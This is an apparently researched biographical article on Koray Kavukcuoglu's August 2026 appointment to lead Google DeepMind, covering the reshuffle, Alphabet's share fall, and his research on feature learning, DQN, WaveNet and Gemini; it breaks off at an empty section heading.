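# Koray Kavukcuoglu takes charge of Google DeepMind, August 2026

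## The appointment of 5 August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, as senior vice president. Kavukcuoglu, a Turkish engineer and AI researcher, had worked there for 13 years. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory and had been its chief executive, handed over daily management and became its chair.

Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Google created Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging two AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*, and continued to run it from London after Google bought it in 2014 for about $650 million. The engineer Jeff Dean co-founded Google Brain within Google in the United States in 2011 and led it.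 The two groups did their research separately until OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 caught Google off guard. Pichai then merged them, with Hassabis as chief executive of the new unit and Dean as its chief scientist, according to Cai's *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* for Reuters. The merger gave Hassabis a larger team and a bigger role in setting Google's AI policy and strategy, according to ITPro's *Demis Hassabis*.

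The laboratory's best-known product is Gemini, a name Google uses for both a family of general-purpose AI models and the consumer app that runs on them. By August 2026 the app had more than 950 million monthly users, and the models also powered features of Google's search engine, such as the summaries called AI Overviews.

Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that DeepMind spun out in 2021. Google co-founder Sergey Brin no longer holds an executive title at the company, but a source told Cai for *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that he still informally influences how it trains its models and allocates its resources.

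### The announcement

The news came on a Wednesday, at the end of the working day in London. In a post on Google's blog, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis published the memos each had sent to employees. According to Cai, most of the laboratory's staff learned of the change only as it became public. Within minutes, news also broke that Dean and several other prominent researchers were leaving Google.

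Kavukcuoglu, Pichai wrote, would "step up as SVP of Google DeepMind, reporting to me". Pichai rested the choice on his record at the laboratory, where he had started the deep learning team and led work on DQN, a program that learned to play video games, and on WaveNet, a generator of speech. Hassabis added that Kavukcuoglu would remain Google's chief AI architect, a company-wide post whose main task is to get Gemini into Google's products. Set beside the arrangements of the previous year, the two memos give this picture:

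| | Until 5 August 2026 | From 5 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kavukcuoglu's posts | Chief technology officer of Google DeepMind; chief AI architect of Google | Senior vice president of Google DeepMind; chief AI architect of Google |
| Kavukcuoglu reports to | Hassabis as chief technology officer; Pichai as chief AI architect | Pichai |
| Hassabis's posts | Chief executive of Google DeepMind; chief executive of Isomorphic Labs | Chair of Google DeepMind; chief scientist of Alphabet; chief executive of Isomorphic Labs |

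Pichai had already made Kavukcuoglu a senior vice president in June 2025, when he also gave him the newly created post of chief AI architect, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Kavukcuoglu did not yet run the whole laboratory. Reuters (2025), citing a memo by Pichai, reported that he answered to Pichai for putting AI into products and to Hassabis for his work as the laboratory's chief technology officer. After the August change, he no longer reported to Hassabis. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis named a new chief technology officer.

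Neither of them explained why the title of chief executive had lapsed. Google DeepMind now has a chair and a senior vice president, and the only chief executive above its staff is Pichai. A Google spokesperson told Cai that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for the laboratory. A spokesperson also told Nolan (2026), for the Fortune report *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. If both statements hold, the missing title does little to reduce his authority inside the laboratory. Its effect on the laboratory's standing within Google is harder to judge, though three of the laboratory's engineers told Nolan that they saw it as a loss of independence.

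### What Kavukcuoglu oversees

Pichai's memo puts Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini model development, "Frontier AI research", the Gemini app and the developer teams. Model development includes Gemini 4, which Hassabis mentioned and which was still unreleased. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind* takes the developer teams to be those that work with developers, the programmers who build their own software on Google's models.

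Pichai's texts differ on how far his authority over research extends. ANI's *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026) reproduces a post on X from the same day in which Pichai made him responsible for "all aspects of model development" and for Google DeepMind's research, without the word "frontier". The difference could matter because the laboratory also does scientific research that has little to do with the next Gemini model. The wider wording is probably right, since neither memo assigns that research to anyone else. An Alphabet spokesperson also told Cai that Hassabis will have few people reporting to him, so he can hardly be managing a large scientific staff.

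In a 2024 reorganization, Google moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind under Hassabis. According to Google's *The AI opportunity*, the company expected that having the people who make the models work closely with the people who make the app would get new models to users sooner and information about their use back to researchers faster. Google also expected the move to help with post-training, the stage after a model's main training in which developers tune it for instructions, reasoning, tool use and safety. Josh Woodward, who had run the company's experimental products group, Google Labs, took over the app in April 2025, according to Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*. He is the "Josh" whom both memos mention alongside Kavukcuoglu.

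At a meeting of the whole unit on 6 August, Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis told employees that several nontechnical teams would move out of Google DeepMind and into Google's corporate reporting structure, according to two people with knowledge of the meeting who spoke to Cai. The previous day's memos had not mentioned the move. The two men said that daily work would otherwise stay the same and that Kavukcuoglu would remain in charge of Gemini, whose development he had overseen for more than a year. Hassabis had written in his memo that the models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "as they have been for a while". The appointment mostly formalized an existing arrangement for the people building Gemini, and it changed more for the rest of the laboratory.

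### What Hassabis keeps

Hassabis remains chief executive of Isomorphic Labs and intends to spend more time on it. As chair of Google DeepMind, he will advise Kavukcuoglu, Woodward and the other leaders from the laboratory's new offices in London, and he will work with Pichai on what he calls "strategic and global AGI matters". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though its exact definition is disputed. An Alphabet spokesperson described the role to Cai as research and strategy on AGI's effects on society.

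Alphabet created its post of chief scientist for Hassabis. The post is easy to confuse with that of Dean, who was chief scientist of Alphabet's subsidiary Google until he left on the same day.

Neither Pichai nor Hassabis specified any powers that come with the chair. Their memos describe Hassabis advising, staying "closely connected" and helping to influence what is to come, but not approving budgets or releases. Together with the spokesperson's remark about the final say, this makes the role look advisory, although Hassabis may have more influence than his job description suggests because he is a founder and Nobel laureate. Pichai presented the change as a rise for both men, writing in his memo that Kavukcuoglu was stepping up and on X that Hassabis was "stepping up". Some employees in London asked whether Hassabis had been promoted or demoted, Nolan reports.

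### The reasons they gave

Pichai argued that Google had two urgent jobs and needed a leader for each. It had to speed up its work on models and products and stay level with the most capable AI available anywhere. He also wrote that there had "never been a more important moment to shape the future of AGI and science". Hassabis was already spending much of his time on engagements outside the company, and he and Pichai had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis give his full attention to AGI.

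Hassabis presented the change as a personal decision. He wrote that he had worked towards AGI all his life and now felt that it was "close at hand". He said handing over daily operations would give him the time and space to think about the big picture. In a separate social media post, quoted in AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026), he put more stress on science and on using AI to help cure disease.

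Kavukcuoglu also wrote to staff, with a different emphasis. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes him as saying that the mission to build AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity would not change. But his first concern was to find "the clearest possible path" to delivering the planned Gemini models, and he asked for "absolute intention and velocity".

The delay behind that urgency is not mentioned in the two memos Google published. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the company's next flagship model, had been due in June and was still unreleased. Pichai wrote instead about demand for Flash, the smaller and cheaper line of Gemini models, a new model for cybersecurity, and more than 900 million downloads of Gemma, Google's family of openly available models. He acknowledged only that there were "areas where we need to improve". Alphabet gave Cai no details about what had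 prompted the moves or why they happened on the same day. The reasons in the memos may well be sincere, but they do more to explain why Hassabis would want a new job than why the moves happened on that date.

### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Alphabet's shares closed at $360.13 on 5 August, down $15.22 or 4.05%, according to Briefing.com's closing *Stock Market Update* (2026). They had been down as much as 5.4% earlier in the day, according to Investing.com's *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits* (2026). Several large technology companies fell that day, including Microsoft, which lost 1.1%. The Nasdaq index lost 0.8%, according to a market report in Newsday (2026), while the broader S&P 500 lost 0.2%. Alphabet's heavy weight in both indexes accounts for some of their decline, but most of its own 4% fall was particular to the company.

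That figure is not a reliable measure of what investors thought of Kavukcuoglu, because they learned almost at once that the laboratory had a new head, that its founder was stepping back and that some of the most senior people behind Gemini were leaving. Dean, who had been at Google for 27 years, was leaving to start a company called Discovery Loop with three other well-known engineers and researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Pichai's memo named only Dean and Ghemawat, but the startup's website listed all four founders the same day, according to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*.

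Briefing.com attributed the fall in the shares to Dean's exit alone. Its midday *Stock Market Update* (2026) describes a sharp drop just after noon in New York, following a Wall Street Journal report that Dean was leaving, and puts the shares at $360.04 by 12:25. They closed nine cents above that, so all of the day's net loss had occurred by then. Other outlets gave broader explanations. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, linked a fall of around 5% to the reshuffle at Google DeepMind, and Investing.com cited both the restructuring and the departures.

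The timing seems to favor Briefing.com's account, but not by much, since the news about Hassabis had come out only minutes before the news about Dean. Brian Mulberry, an analyst at Zacks Investment Management, also focused on the departures, telling Reuters he expected the loss of the four to "leave a mark for some time". A source told Cai that senior leaders of Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI to other businesses, welcomed the appointment the same day because they expected it to help them sell more AI. Some investors may have thought so too but sold anyway because of the news about Dean; a single closing price doesn't show the two reactions separately.

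## Research on language, games and speech, 2008 to 2018

The research that Pichai cited in August 2026 was about ten years old or older. DQN dates from 2013 and WaveNet from 2016, and Kavukcuoglu had worked on computer vision and language before either. In all of this work, he and his co-authors gave neural networks data that was as raw as possible and trained them to learn which properties of a picture, a sentence or a sound were useful. Previously, engineers had decided in advance which properties a program should measure.

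### From aerospace engineering to deep learning

Kavukcuoglu came to computer science fairly late. He earned a bachelor's degree in aerospace engineering at the Middle East Technical University in Ankara in 1999 and a master's in the same subject in 2003, according to T-VINE's *Turkish AI pioneer Koray Kavukcuoglu takes the helm at Google DeepMind*. In between, he worked for four years and two months as a research and development engineer at Roketsan, a Turkish rocket and missile company, according to Cengiz's *Koray Kavukcuoglu*.

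He then moved to New York University (NYU), where he earned a master's degree in computer science by 2005 and stayed for a doctorate under Yann LeCun. LeCun is a pioneer of deep learning, a form of machine learning in which neural networks with many layers learn their own internal features from data. Cengiz gives 2010 as the end of the doctorate, but the title page of the thesis is dated January 2011. He may have finished the work in 2010 and received the degree early in 2011.

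A feature is a measurable property that helps a program tell things apart, such as an edge at a certain angle in a photograph. Several of the most successful features for recognizing objects at the time were designed by hand. In *Learning Feature Hierarchies for Object Recognition*, Kavukcuoglu (2011) proposed that programs learn features instead, using pictures without labels because these are plentiful. He started from sparse coding, a method in which the program keeps a dictionary of small patterns and describes each patch of a picture as a sum of a few of them. The dictionary consisted of edges at various angles and positions after training on photographs, and of pen strokes after training on handwritten digits.

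Sparse coding was slow because the program had to search for the best combination of patterns for every new patch. Kavukcuoglu trained a second function to predict the result of that search in a single step, and in one comparison the prediction was more than 100 times faster than the search. A program that learns from isolated patches also stores the same pattern many times in its dictionary, with each copy slightly shifted. In *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition*, Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues (2010) reduced this repetition by training on larger windows of the picture.

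The thesis includes tests on everyday objects, handwritten digits and pedestrians in photographs. On one set of pictures, filters with random values did surprisingly well when labeled examples were very scarce, and learned filters did clearly better only when there were many. The method soon became less common, as most researchers in object recognition after 2012 trained deep networks directly on large collections of labeled pictures.

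### One network for four language tasks

During his doctorate Kavukcuoglu also worked at NEC Laboratories America, a corporate research laboratory in Princeton, New Jersey. Cengiz lists internships there in 2008 and 2009, one at Siemens in 2007 and one at Google in the summer of 2010. According to T-VINE, NEC was where he worked before DeepMind, so he may have returned after the internships. In his thesis he thanks the researchers Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston for "the opportunity to work with them".

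That opportunity led to the work LeCun probably had in mind in August 2026, when he said that Kavukcuoglu's early research helped convince people that AI could fundamentally change how machines process language. His comment appears in *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. LeCun did not name a paper. Kavukcuoglu's thesis was about pictures, so the obvious candidate is a paper on language that he wrote with Collobert, Weston and three others. It lists NEC as his main affiliation and NYU as his second.

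In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) addressed four standard tasks: labeling each word as a noun, verb and so on; marking off phrases; finding the names of people and places; and working out who did what to whom. Specialists had built separate programs for these tasks, each with its own hand-designed features. The last task, called semantic role labeling, needed the most preparation, because the best programs first worked out one or more complete grammatical trees for the sentence.

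Collobert and colleagues used much the same network for all four tasks. They gave each of the 100,000 most common words in their training text a list of 50 numbers, called a word embedding. To label a word, the network passed the embeddings of that word and its two neighbors on either side through further layers, which gave each possible label a score. For semantic roles, it used the whole sentence. Training adjusted the embeddings and the layers together, so that a word's embedding came to reflect how people use the word.

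At first, trained only on labeled text, the network worked moderately well but trailed the specialist programs on every task. Many words appeared too rarely in that text for the network to learn good numbers for them. For example, "persuade" and "collation" were among the ten words whose lists of numbers were most similar to that of "France".

To remedy this, Collobert and colleagues used about 852 million words of unlabeled text from Wikipedia and Reuters news. They took a stretch of 11 words, made a false copy by replacing the middle word, and trained the network to score the real text higher than the copy. Nobody had to label the text, because the original wording supplied the right answers. After about seven weeks of training, the closest words to "France" were "Austria", "Belgium" and "Germany". The researchers then used the improved lists as the starting point for the four tasks.

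The score for finding names rose from 81.47 to 88.67 out of 100, just under the 89.31 of the specialist program used for comparison. For semantic roles it rose from 70.99 to 74.15, still well short of the specialist program's 77.92. The specialist programs also stayed narrowly ahead on the other two tasks. Still, one general design had come close to them, which was a strong argument against building new features for every task. The larger of two text collections mostly gave better results than the smaller, and Collobert and colleagues expected even larger ones to help further.

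Large language models, which learn from far more unlabeled text and can label a sentence on request, have since replaced this system. LeCun's remark therefore seems a fair description of the paper's influence. It is less clear how much credit Kavukcuoglu deserves, since he was fifth of six authors and Collobert and Weston had published an earlier version of the approach without him in 2008.

### DQN: learning games from the screen

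Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind in 2012, according to T-VINE and Cengiz, while it was still an independent start-up. In August 2026 Pichai said he had been there for 13 years, and Hassabis said he had worked with Kavukcuoglu for more than 13. These figures agree if he arrived in late 2012.

About a year later, DeepMind had a program called DQN (deep Q-network) that learned to play video games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) tested it on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular around 1980. DQN combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions instead of showing it correct answers.

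Others had tried this combination with mixed success. In the early 1990s a program called TD-Gammon taught itself backgammon with a small neural network and reached a superhuman level, but early attempts to do the same in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Researchers had also shown that training could become unstable when they combined neural networks with Q-learning, which DQN uses. Many of them therefore kept to simpler models with hand-designed features.

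#### From picture to action

DQN received the picture on the screen, the change in the score, a signal when the game ended and a list of the possible joystick actions. It had no information about what a ball or an enemy looked like. The program turned each picture gray, shrank it and cut out a square of 84 by 84 pixels around the playing area. It then gave the network the last four of these squares together, because a single picture does not show which way a ball is moving.

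The network had two layers of small filters that respond to visual patterns, then a layer of 256 units, then one output for each of the 4 to 18 actions a game allowed. The units were rectifiers, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Mnih and colleagues cite two papers for this choice, one of them a 2009 study of object recognition that Kavukcuoglu wrote with LeCun and two others during his doctorate.

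Each output is an action value, usually written *Q*. It estimates how many points the player will collect from now on if it takes that action and then plays as well as possible. Later points count for less. If the discount factor γ (gamma) is 0.99, a point one decision away counts as 0.99 and a point 100 decisions away as about 0.37. In the submarine game Seaquest, the predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as DQN's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back once the enemy was gone.

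DQN began training with entirely random actions, which let it explore the game. Over the first million of 10 million training frames, the share of random actions fell to 10%. The rest of the time, DQN chose the action with the highest estimated value.

#### A single update

Nobody can tell the network the true value of an action, so DQN built a training target from its own later estimate:

target = *r* + γ max *Q*(next screen, next action)

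Here *r* is the reward that DQN has just received, and "max" means the highest value among the actions available on the next screen. If an action earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the best action on the next screen has an estimated value of 5, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95.

If the network had estimated the value of the first action at 5.5, it was 0.45 below the target of 5.95. Training slightly changes the network's connections so that its next estimate for that action is closer to the target. If the action had ended the game, there would be no next screen and the target would be just 1. Over millions of frames, these small corrections carry information about a reward back to the earlier actions that made it possible.

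The reward of 1 is realistic because Mnih and colleagues set every gain in points to 1 and every loss to −1 when training DQN. This let them use the same settings for games with very different scoring, but it meant DQN could not distinguish large gains from small ones.

#### Keeping the training stable

Successive screens in a game look almost alike, so a network that learns from them in order gets a one-sided set of examples. DQN's choices also affect what it will learn from next. If it currently rates moving left highest, most of the new examples will come from the left side of the screen, and the network may get stuck with a poor strategy.

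DQN addressed both problems with experience replay. At each step the program stored the screens before and after, the action and the reward, and its memory held the most recent million frames. For each update it drew 32 of these experiences at random, which mixed old and new situations, and it could use each experience many times. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance dropped severely when the researchers switched replay off, and compares the technique to the way the brain replays recent experiences during rest and sleep.

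Another problem was that the target could move during training. In the example above, raising the estimate from 5.5 towards 5.95 changes the same network that produced the 5 for the next screen. Since the two screens are similar, that 5 may rise too, moving the target away as the estimate approaches it. For the enlarged 2015 version, DeepMind therefore added a target network, a second copy of the network used only to supply the values for the target. The program updates the copy only at intervals, so the target in the example would stay at 5.95 until the next update.

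#### Results and failures

The human player in the 2013 tests was an expert who played each game for about two hours. The last column of the table shows the results on the scale Kumaran and Hassabis later used, where random play is 0% and the human player is 100%.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
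| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat the expert at three of the seven games. Mnih and colleagues call its result on Beam Rider close to human performance, though its score was little more than half the expert's. They attribute its three worst results to the need for long-term strategies. DQN set new records for learning programs in six games. In the seventh, Space Invaders, a program that evolved its strategies had a higher best score, helped by a hand-made detector that located the objects.

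The enlarged version appeared in *Nature* in February 2015 and covered 49 games, using the same network design and settings for all. The system outperformed earlier machine learning methods in 43 of them. Kumaran and Hassabis report that it reached over 75% of a professional games tester's level in more than half of the games. In Breakout, where the player knocks down a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball would bounce behind the wall and destroy it.

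The phrase "human-level control" in the *Nature* article's title is accurate only for the overall result. In a few games, DQN learned next to nothing. The best-known failure is Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to climb down ladders and get past a rolling skull to reach a key before earning any points. Random moves almost never get that far, so the reward in the stored experiences was nearly always 0 and DQN had almost no successes to learn from.

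According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a 2020 system succeeded at 57 Atari games using an additional controller that managed the learning in each game. Stronger systems of this kind have replaced DQN, which researchers now use mainly for teaching and as a baseline. In 2015, Kumaran and Hassabis hoped that such technology would one day let people ask the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. The assistants that can do this today run on large language models such as Gemini.

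### WaveNet: speech one sample at a time

WaveNet, which DeepMind presented in September 2016, also worked with raw data, in this case sound. At the time, computers produced speech in two main ways. Some systems stitched together short pieces of recorded speech. Others used a statistical model to predict the settings of a vocoder, a program that turns a compact description of a voice into sound, and the result often sounded muffled. In *WaveNet*, van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016) had a neural network generate the sound wave directly, without stitching recordings together or using a vocoder.

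A digital recording is a series of numbers, called samples, that trace the sound wave. WaveNet worked with 16,000 samples per second and predicted each one from those before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. Recordings usually allow 65,536 values for a sample, so van den Oord and colleagues rounded each sample to one of 256 values, with finer steps for quiet sounds than for loud ones. For each new sample, the network gave each of the 256 values a probability, and the program picked a value according to these probabilities and added it to the series.

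#### How ten layers cover 1,024 samples

The hard part was giving the network enough context, because at 16,000 samples per second even a short vowel takes up more than a thousand samples. WaveNet used convolutions, layers that apply the same small filter at every position in the series. The convolutions were causal, meaning the filters covered only present and past samples, because the network must not use samples it has yet to predict.

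Consider a filter that combines two neighboring samples. Each further layer of such filters adds only one sample to the network's reach, so four layers cover 5 samples, and it would take 1,023 layers to cover 1,024. WaveNet's filters had gaps in them, which engineers call dilation. In the first layer, with a dilation of 1, the filter combines two adjacent samples. In the second layer the dilation is 2: the filter combines two results that lie two steps apart and that each cover two samples, so it covers four. With a dilation of 4, the third layer covers eight. The reach doubles with every layer, and the tenth, with a dilation of 512, covers 1,024 samples. Adding up the gaps gives the same answer:

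1 + (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 1 + 1,023 = 1,024

At 16,000 samples per second, that is 64 milliseconds. This is still very short, so van den Oord and colleagues stacked several of these ten-layer blocks. The networks they used to read text aloud covered 240 milliseconds.

#### From babble to sentences

Without a text to read, WaveNet produced fluent speech in made-up words, with realistic intonation. It could use only the last two or three speech sounds as context, which was enough to sound natural but too little to form meaningful sentences. A single network learned the voices of 109 speakers and could switch between them. It also reproduced the sounds of their breathing and mouth movements.

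To make WaveNet read a text, the researchers also gave it information at each moment, such as the current speech sound and its place in the word and the sentence. The voice sounded natural but sometimes stressed the wrong words, because the melody of a sentence extends over much more than 240 milliseconds. Van den Oord and colleagues solved this with a separate model that predicted the pitch in much longer time steps. WaveNet thus still depended on other programs to analyze the text and to predict the pitch and the length of each speech sound.

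Paid native speakers then rated 100 test sentences for naturalness on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which system had produced them:

| Source of the speech | North American English | Mandarin Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model with vocoder | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Stitched recordings | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Human speaker | 4.55 | 4.21 |

WaveNet closed about half of the gap between the best older system and a human speaker in English, and more than two thirds of it in Mandarin. In English comparisons, listeners preferred WaveNet 49.3% of the time and speech stitched together from recordings 20.1% of the time, with no preference in the rest. In Mandarin, they had no preference between WaveNet and the best older system in more than half of the comparisons, but chose WaveNet more often in the rest.

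The comparison was fair in one important respect, because all three systems learned from the same recordings. But it covered only one professional female voice per language, and the researchers built the older systems themselves, so the test does not show how WaveNet compared with other companies' products. They also tried WaveNet on music, but because of its short memory, the style, instruments and volume could change from one second to the next.

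#### Into Google's products

The first version was too slow for everyday use. During training, this kind of network can process all the samples of a recording in parallel because they are already known. When it generates speech, it must finish each sample before starting the next, so one second of sound takes 16,000 rounds of computation. DeepMind's researchers avoided this by training a second network to imitate the first while producing all the samples in parallel.

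In October 2017 Google put the faster version of WaveNet into Google Assistant for US English and Japanese. Google Cloud began offering WaveNet voices to customers in 2018. WaveNet, unlike DQN, gave Kavukcuoglu an early example of DeepMind research that reached a Google product within about a year. Many newer speech systems predict compressed codes, each standing for many audio samples, instead of generating one sample at a time as WaveNet did.

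### The question of credit

Google's accounts of Kavukcuoglu's part in these two systems differ. In the memo he published with Hassabis, Pichai wrote that Kavukcuoglu had "led the way on breakthroughs like WaveNet and DQN". In a post on X, which ANI reproduces, Pichai described him as "driving" them. Google's *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, an official biography from before the promotion, more cautiously credits both to "his team".

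Good evidence supports the stronger wording for DQN. Volodymyr Mnih was the first author of both papers, a position that in this field usually goes to the person who did most of the work, and Kavukcuoglu was second on both. The *Nature* article had 19 authors and listed their contributions under five headings. Kavukcuoglu appears under four, for framing the problem, developing and testing the algorithms, managing the project and writing the text, but not under the one for building the test platform. No other author appears under more than three.

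Besides Kavukcuoglu, only Mnih, David Silver and Andrei Rusu worked on the algorithms. He managed the project jointly with Hassabis, Shane Legg and Helen King, so "led the way" is justified as long as it doesn't mean that he led alone. The team also combined ideas much older than DeepMind. Christopher Watkins had developed Q-learning and Long-Ji Lin had used experience replay by the early 1990s, and Martin Riedmiller, a co-author of the 2013 paper, had published a close forerunner of DQN in 2005.

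There is less evidence of Kavukcuoglu's role in WaveNet. The paper lists nine authors, with Aäron van den Oord first and Kavukcuoglu last. The others are Sander Dieleman, Heiga Zen, Karen Simonyan, Oriol Vinyals, Alex Graves, Nal Kalchbrenner and Andrew Senior. The last place often goes to the senior researcher who supervised the work, but this is only a custom, and the paper has no note on who did what. In the acknowledgements, van den Oord and colleagues thank Hassabis "for managing the project".

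Two papers from earlier in 2016 are better evidence of Kavukcuoglu's role. They introduced a method for generating pictures one pixel at a time with neural networks, which WaveNet then applied to sound. Van den Oord was again the first author and Kavukcuoglu the last, and the earlier paper had only one other author, Kalchbrenner. In a group that small, Kavukcuoglu can hardly have been a distant manager. Van den Oord has the best claim to be WaveNet's main inventor, but Kavukcuoglu was probably a senior partner in this research from the beginning, so "his team" describes his role better than "driving" does.

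Pichai, Google and The Straits Times all credit Kavukcuoglu with founding DeepMind's deep learning team. None of them gives a date, but it cannot have been before he joined in 2012, and nothing in the author lists is inconsistent with the claim. T-VINE's profile connects him with AlphaFold, and Cengiz's adds DeepMind's programs for Go and chess. Neither explains what he did on these projects, so they are weak evidence of his personal contribution.

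Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering elected Kavukcuoglu a fellow in 2022. Its citation, *Koray Kavukcuoglu FREng*, praises his "deep technical knowledge" and his ability to run a large research organization. It also mentions more than 100,000 references to his work by other researchers. That number shows how influential the papers were, but it doesn't measure his share of the credit, since each co-author of a paper gets the full count.

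LeCun's judgment in August 2026 was similar. He called Kavukcuoglu, his former doctoral student, "a great engineer" who had "developed excellent research management skills" at DeepMind. LeCun is hardly neutral, but even he did not present Kavukcuoglu as the inventor of either system.

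## From research manager to chief AI architect, 2018 to July 2026

Before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the startup had about 55 or 60 employees, and Kavukcuoglu, by his own account, reviewed nearly everything they wrote. During the negotiations, Dean flew to London with several colleagues, sat through more than a dozen talks and then asked to see the code. Kavukcuoglu took him through it file by file. The two men told the story in May 2026 at Google's annual developer conference, I/O, in a conversation that The Transcript Desk published as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*.

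### Head of research and chief technology officer

He later became vice president of research. Google's biography omits the date, but he held the post by April 2023, according to Tech Newsday's *Google forms new AI research unit, Google DeepMind* (2023). By then he had some experience with large language models. DeepMind's 2021 paper on the Gopher model lists him second to last among its many authors, and a 2022 paper on training chatbots with human judgments lists him near the end, next to Hassabis. Those positions usually indicate supervision, so he was probably overseeing this research more than doing it.

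The 2023 merger widened his authority. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) put him in charge of a new Scientific Board to oversee the progress and direction of research across the merged laboratory. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had been leading Google Brain, joined the research leadership and reported to Kavukcuoglu, who had been head of research at DeepMind. The memo gave the board no budget and no say over products, so the appointment is better evidence of his standing among researchers than of power within Google.

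Kavukcuoglu was vice president of research and technology when Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In an interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering, he named evaluations, which developers use to test what a model can do and how people might misuse it, as one of the most important ways to make advanced AI safer. He wanted the summit to lead to better evaluations, and he thought no single organization knew enough to identify all of a model's risks.

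He became chief technology officer of Google DeepMind sometime between that summit and June 2025, when Reuters reported that he already held the post. According to his official biography, he led the development of the laboratory's generative models and their integration into Google's products. The biography covers two posts in one sentence, but developing the models fits the role of chief technology officer, and integrating them into products fits that of chief AI architect.

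### Who led Gemini

Before the merger, Google was funding competing efforts to build large language models. Vinyals led some of this work at DeepMind, while Dean helped steer projects in California, including the language model PaLM. Dean recalled writing in a half-page memo that the split was silly because it divided the best ideas and the computing power. Work on a shared model began in early 2023. Its name, Gemini, is Latin for "twins" and refers to the two groups.

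Explaining the change, Kavukcuoglu said that AI research ten years earlier had been mostly exploration, and that how a laboratory organized its teams had not mattered much. Building a leading model had since become a major operation that required many researchers to work together on the same problems.

*Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, names more than 30 people as leads or co-leads for areas such as text, images, data, safety, evaluation and infrastructure. Some pairs included someone from each of the two old groups. Rohan Anil, the first author of Google's report on PaLM 2, led the work on text with Sebastian Borgeaud, who came from DeepMind. The app had its own leads, and Brin is listed as a core contributor. Kavukcuoglu is not among the leads for individual areas.

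Dean and Vinyals were the first technical leads of the whole project. Google added Noam Shazeer as a co-lead in August 2024 (Cai, 2024, *Google appoints former Character.AI founder as co-lead of its AI models*). Shazeer had joined Google in 2000 and co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. He later left and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google paid billions of dollars to license Character.AI's technology and bring him and a few colleagues back.

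Cai's account of the 2024 staff memo mentions only these three as co-leads. By May 2026, Kavukcuoglu was appearing beside them as the fourth. Google does not seem to have announced this as a separate appointment, and he most likely grew into the role through his management posts. The way the four men described their work supports this:

- Dean was thinking about the hardware that future models would run on.
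- Shazeer concentrated on the design of the models.
- Vinyals had moved from models to agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own.
- Kavukcuoglu looked after Gemini's overall direction, its integration into products, the experience of users and the efficiency of the operation.

Kavukcuoglu was therefore a co-lead in a broader and less technical sense than the other three, which explains why press reports seem to contradict each other. The Next Web reported that "both" of Gemini's co-leads, meaning Dean and Vinyals, quit on 5 August 2026, while The Straits Times called Kavukcuoglu the only co-lead remaining at the company. Dean described himself on LinkedIn as "Gemini overall co-technical lead", a label that nobody seems to have applied to Kavukcuoglu.

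| Period | Technical leads of Gemini | Kavukcuoglu's role |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to August 2024 | Dean, Vinyals | Vice president of research, then of research and technology |
| August 2024 to June 2026 | Dean, Vinyals, Shazeer | Chief technology officer by June 2025; also chief AI architect from June 2025 and a Gemini co-lead by May 2026 |
| June 2026 to 5 August 2026 | Dean, Vinyals (Shazeer left for OpenAI) | The same three roles |
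| From 5 August 2026 | None of the three | Head of Google DeepMind and last remaining co-lead |

### The post of chief AI architect

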